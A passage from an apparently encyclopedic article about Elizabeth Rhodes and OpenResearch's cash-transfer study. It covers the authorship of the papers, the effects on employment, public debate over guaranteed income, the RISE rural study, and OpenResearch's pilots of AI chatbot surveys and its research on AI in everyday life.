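| Employment | Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik, Broockman, Krause, Miller | July 2024 |
| Health | Miller, Rhodes, Bartik, Broockman, Krause, Vivalt | July 2024 |
| Spending and finances | Bartik, Rhodes, Broockman, Krause, Miller, Vivalt | August 2024 |
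| Politics | Broockman, Rhodes, Bartik, Dotson, Miller, Krause, Vivalt | December 2024 |
| Parents and children | Krause, Rhodes, Miller, Bartik, Broockman, Vivalt | July 2025 |

Karina Dotson, who joined the team for the politics paper, manages research and insights at OpenResearch.

The order of names on the papers doesn't show what each author contributed. According to a note in the health paper, all its authors made fundamental contributions to the science. Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) calls Miller that paper's lead author. Vivalt presented the employment paper at an NBER conference, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. That headline credits Vivalt with leading the study, and OpenResearch credits Rhodes with the same role. The safest description is that Rhodes directed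 the study as a whole and co-authored the five papers.

### After the payments

The team kept surveying participants after the last payment in October 2023 to learn whether the effects would fade, last or grow. A supplementary plan by Vivalt and colleagues sets out how they will analyze outcomes up to March 2026. They posted it after they had begun analyzing some of the later data, so it protects less well against selective reporting than a plan written in advance. To limit this, they kept to the original plan's outcomes and methods as far as they could. Some of the earlier measures are missing because the later surveys were shorter and entirely online, and because the monthly payments had ended.

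According to the employment paper, recipients' employment and earnings fell further behind the control group's over time during the program, then seemed to start catching up near the end, when recipients also did more to look for work. In an early result based on state records from after the program, the gaps were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The estimates were still fairly large, though, so it is too early to say that the effect on work has gone.

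On September 16, 2026, OpenResearch announced the release of the study's data, according to its *Announcements*. It had already published its survey questions and analysis plans. Its *Documentation* also includes the January 2020 study proposal. The public dataset has three years of survey answers, which let outside researchers check many of the estimates. They probably can't use it to check the larger employment effect in the state earnings records, because the team had to analyze those records inside secure data facilities.

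## Leading OpenResearch and explaining the results in public (2024 to 2026)

Rhodes said little in public while the payments were going out. When Hinchliffe and Abrams interviewed her for Fortune in February 2024, four months after the last payment, they noted that she had rarely given interviews. In July 2024, she began publicly explaining the results, which did not fully support either side of the debate over guaranteed income. She later appeared with her co-author David Broockman on an MS NOW podcast to discuss why the cash had not changed most people's political leanings. She is still research director, according to OpenResearch, and has added several newer projects to her work on cash.

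### Her reading of the results

Rhodes told The 19th in July 2024 that asking whether cash is good is "kind of like saying, 'Is food good?'" She thought it was more useful to ask what effect cash has in different places. Food does more for someone who is hungry than for someone who has just eaten, and the effect of cash similarly depends on what a household lacks. She called cash "an imprecise instrument if you want to move the same outcome for everyone".

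In her interview with Onello, Rhodes contrasted cash, which people can use for different needs, with a housing voucher, which everyone uses for housing. One participant couldn't afford a funeral for her father, who had died of COVID. Another had finished cosmetology school but couldn't pay for the license. Rhodes said some of the stories were "very transformative", while in others the person had been able to buy shampoo. She said she had underestimated how much people would vary, and that the variation made it hard to draw overall conclusions. The lowest-income recipients spent more on food, housing and transportation, those in the middle spent more on rent, and those with the highest incomes showed no clear pattern.

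Variation like this can hide real benefits in an average. If the money improves the mental health of one recipient in ten by 0.3 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations, which is at the limit of what the health paper could rule out over three years. But an average near zero could also mean that some people gained and others lost. Variation could explain almost any disappointing average, so researchers need separate evidence for it, such as effects in groups that the team chose in advance. Individual stories are weaker evidence, because some people in the control group presumably got licenses and better jobs too.

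Rhodes has spoken openly about the limits of cash. In OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024), she pointed out that the money sometimes led to new expenses, as when recipients bought vehicles that then broke down. That December, the headline of Nolan's Business Insider article, *Guaranteed basic income isn't a silver bullet* (2024), expressed her caution. She also used the phrase "silver bullet" with Onello, saying that cash gives people flexibility but that poverty and inequality need a broader set of policies.

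She also told Onello that the people whose lives changed most in the longer term had generally "started off in a better place". If that holds up, the same payment does less lasting good for the people who need it most, which is awkward for a policy aimed at the poor. Parenting, however, improved most among the poorest parents.

### Critics and the fall in work

According to OPB, OpenResearch said of the debate over people's long-term prospects, "Our results provide support for both sides". Mowshowitz (2024) observed in *On the UBI Paper* that many people considered the trial the best data so far on what a universal basic income might do, but disagreed about what to conclude from it.

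Before the results came out, opponents in South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas had passed laws to stop local governments from running guaranteed income programs, arguing that the payments waste taxpayers' money and deter people from working, according to The 19th.

There is a case against guaranteed income even if most people keep working. The team estimated that households earned about 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Raising a household's income by $1 therefore took about $1.39 in payments (1 ÷ 0.72), before counting administration or lost taxes. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure, their jobs were no better, and the early relief from stress faded. A permanent program might reduce work further, because people could count on the money for life and the taxes to fund it would give other workers less reason to earn. Taxpayers would then be funding fairly expensive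 income support that brought few lasting improvements.

Rhodes told Onello that the reductions in working hours were small, "about 2 percent or 1.3 hours per week", and that the people working less were largely single parents. She asked whether anyone should mind if those parents spent the time with their children, and said that looking only at hours involves a value judgment. She also cited a single mother who left a dead-end job drawing blood for a lower-paid one with better prospects, and has since been promoted three times.

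Luke Shaefer, who served on her dissertation committee and advises the study, took a similar view. "It's hard to find the employment impacts as anything but modest," he told The 19th, adding that the results rule out the idea that people given money will simply quit work.

Shaefer is right about quitting, since nearly as many recipients as control participants had jobs at the end. Rhodes's point about single parents has weaker support. Single parents who received the cash were about 4 percentage points more likely to have left their jobs than those in the control group, but the time diaries showed no increase in child care across the whole sample. Her 2 percent figure matches the first version of the employment paper, but the January 2026 revision roughly doubled the estimated effect on employment.

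Better estimates won't settle the disagreement over values. When a parent gives up some pay for time at home, a policymaker who wants recipients to support themselves will see a drawback, while one who wants poor parents to have choices that richer parents already have will see a benefit.

### Supporters who thought the study was misread

Many supporters thought the coverage was too negative. Gerena (2024) objected in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* that the media had treated the study as confirming negative stereotypes about people in financial difficulty. Gerena is chief executive of UpTogether, a nonprofit that gives cash to low-income families.

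The supporters' best argument is that critics judged an antipoverty payment as if it were a jobs program. Recipients spent more on basic needs, and about 26 percent more on helping other people, as The 19th reported. Much of the drop in hours came from people under 30, who were more likely to be seeking education or training. Critics also reached their verdict early, since the first papers left out long-term outcomes and any benefits for children, as University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) warned.

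Taylor Jo Isenberg directs the Economic Security Project, which helped fund some of the first guaranteed income programs. She added that participants had been trying to get through a "pretty tumultuous" few years. The pandemic can't by itself explain why recipients worked less than control participants, because both groups lived through it, but it may have changed the size of the effect. Rhodes noted that for parents whose children were in remote schooling, the money changed when and how it made sense to go back to work.

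Some supporters overstated their case as well. The Economic Security Project's *New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income’s Critical Role in Supporting Families* (2024) credited cash with "boosting income, fostering economic mobility, and encouraging entrepreneurship". Recipients' incomes were higher only when the payments were counted. The team found no improvement in job quality and no significant overall increase in new businesses. The results on children, released a year later, were mixed.

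Rhodes has kept some distance from this side too. "We aren't a policy or advocacy organization," she told Onello. But she also told The 19th that cash "moves some things — sometimes many things — for most everyone", which is more than the trial can establish. Researchers can compare the two groups' averages, but they can't see what any one recipient would have done without the money, so they can't show that nearly everyone benefited.

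### What Rhodes and Altman have said about AI

Altman has made bolder claims, saying in 2021 that AI could generate enough wealth to pay every American adult $13,500 a year, according to Hinchliffe and Abrams. The University of Toronto article *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* traces the project to his belief that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces workers. Altman declined to discuss the first findings with OPB.

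Rhodes has described his motives more broadly. She told Hinchliffe and Abrams that he was "definitely thinking about future labor market changes" but also recognized present problems with how the country distributes resources and opportunities. She mentioned only the first motive to Onello, saying that he originally wanted to find ways to mitigate job losses from AI. She said her own interest was in the existing safety net and how to better support people on low incomes. She did not predict in either interview how many jobs AI would eliminate, or say that cash could make up for them.

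She has also corrected the universal basic income (UBI) label that links the study to Altman's idea. "So technically, this is not a UBI," she said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, as Business Insider reported. She added that a real UBI, paid to everyone in a community, would be "really difficult to test".

### What the trial can say about job loss from AI

Altman's $13,500 a year is $1,125 a month, close to the $1,000 recipients got, so the trial is a fair test of how people use roughly that amount. It is otherwise a poor model of an economy in which AI has replaced many workers.

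Recipients knew the money was temporary, so some may have kept jobs they would have left if the payments were permanent. Others may have taken time off because they could afford it only while the payments lasted. These effects are opposite, so the trial doesn't show whether permanent payments would reduce work more or less than temporary ones.

The participants also had low incomes, and most kept working, so the money was an addition worth about 40 percent of their average household income. The same $12,000 a year would replace only a fifth of a lost $60,000 salary. Large-scale job loss from AI could affect many people with salaries like that, as well as people over 40, whom the study excluded.

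The biggest difference is the job market. Employment rose in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic, so recipients who wanted work usually had some hope of finding it. If AI removed jobs permanently, critics' main worry, that recipients work less, would matter less, because a person who left a scarce job would make room for someone else. It would matter much more whether the economy could pay for the transfers and how they would affect prices and wages, but the trial can't resolve either question.

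In the panel discussion *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, Kelsey Piper recalled that when she was in college, people already imagined a basic income as the good outcome of automation. She added that researchers have since run many experiments with cash. If workers displaced by AI responded as recipients in OpenResearch's study did, by taking longer to find jobs that were no better, $1,000 a month would help with their bills but would probably not move many of them into new careers.

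### The rural study

OpenResearch's largest new project is the Rural Income for Self Empowerment (RISE) study. It follows people who receive money from GiveDirectly, a nonprofit that specializes in cash transfers. OpenResearch's *RISE in collaboration with GiveDirectly* (2025) announced it as a study of economic mobility that would also examine what people need besides money.

The program pays $1,500 a month for 16 months in Mercer County, West Virginia; Beaufort County, North Carolina; and Warren County, Mississippi. Adults with household incomes up to 200 percent of the poverty level could apply. GiveDirectly's program chose 1,680 applicants at random, and 1,479 of them agreed to take part in the research, according to OpenResearch's *RISE*. Their household income averages $18,600, so the payments of $18,000 a year nearly double it.

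Participants answer long surveys at the start and end, and six shorter ones in between. The team also conducts three rounds of interviews, and an ethnographer stays in each community three times to observe daily life. The final survey round is to begin in February 2027, and the last payments are due that May.

OpenResearch's *RISE Research Project now underway* (2026) calls the study descriptive, and the published design includes no control group. The study can show in detail how people's lives change while they receive the money, but it can't separate the effect of the cash from changes that would have happened anyway. It will also provide little evidence about whole local economies, because recipients make up about 1 percent of the three counties' population.

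OpenResearch's *Participants Enter RISE From Different Starting Points* (2026) reports findings from the start of the program. Participants chose an average of about 10 priorities from a list of 23. When asked what single change would help most, the poorest were most likely to name reliable transportation, while those with higher incomes were most likely to name paying off debt. These findings fit Rhodes's view that people need different things from the same payment, but they don't yet show that the payment affects them differently.

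### Adaptive surveys and AI-assisted analysis

OpenResearch has also tested using an AI chatbot to survey the cash study's participants. Participants had complained that fixed answer choices didn't fit their situations. A chatbot can base its next question on what a person has just written.

The first pilot, which began in July 2025, was about stress and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. About 79 percent of respondents chose to try the chat. OpenResearch's *Can Conversational AI Improve Survey Research?* (2025) describes a participant who first answered only "Bills". After a few more questions, she explained that her car had broken down, she had lost her job because she couldn't get there, and her rent had gone up. In the early results, 58 percent of users preferred the chat to an ordinary survey, while 21 percent found it at least somewhat creepy. These users had all chosen the chat, so respondents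 as a whole would probably have been less enthusiastic.

A second pilot, on employment, combined chat with multiple-choice questions. Only 66 percent of its 2,120 respondents opted in, and about 29 percent of those had a technical error, according to OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026). The chatbot also accepted several incomes that were almost certainly wrong, such as a figure for the wrong time period.

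Even so, the answers are relevant to the dispute over work. Some people had received job offers they couldn't accept because they lacked a car or child care. Others earned money from occasional cleaning, selling at markets or making online content, which they hadn't at first thought of as a job. State records rely on employers' wage reports, which generally miss this kind of work, so they would overstate how many recipients had stopped working if some had moved into it from regular jobs. That might explain part of the gap between the survey and state-record estimates in the employment paper, but OpenResearch has not yet published the full results of the pilot.

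The team uses a language model to assign each conversation codes from a fixed list and select quotes from the participant as evidence. Human reviewers then confirm, correct or add to the codes, and record the reason for each correction so that the team can improve the model's instructions. As of May 2026, this analysis was still under way for both pilots.

### Projects on AI in everyday life

In April 2026 Rhodes began leading a project that studies AI directly, with the sociologists Sudhir Venkatesh of Columbia University and Alford Young of the University of Michigan. OpenResearch's *Introducing Whose AI?* (2026) says they will talk to families, teachers, service providers and community organizations in the United States about how AI is entering people's lives and how much say they have in it. The researchers are especially interested in people who encounter AI through a school, employer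 or public service without choosing to.

OpenResearch's *Whose AI?* says the researchers have no fixed hypotheses. The researchers have not published a sample size or schedule. Open-ended interviews are suitable when researchers don't yet know what to ask, but the interviews won't show how common any experience is or how many people have lost work to AI.

OpenResearch is also exploring whether access to AI tools and education in using them can reduce social divides and spread the technology's benefits. This project is at an earlier stage than the others, and OpenResearch has not published a design for it.
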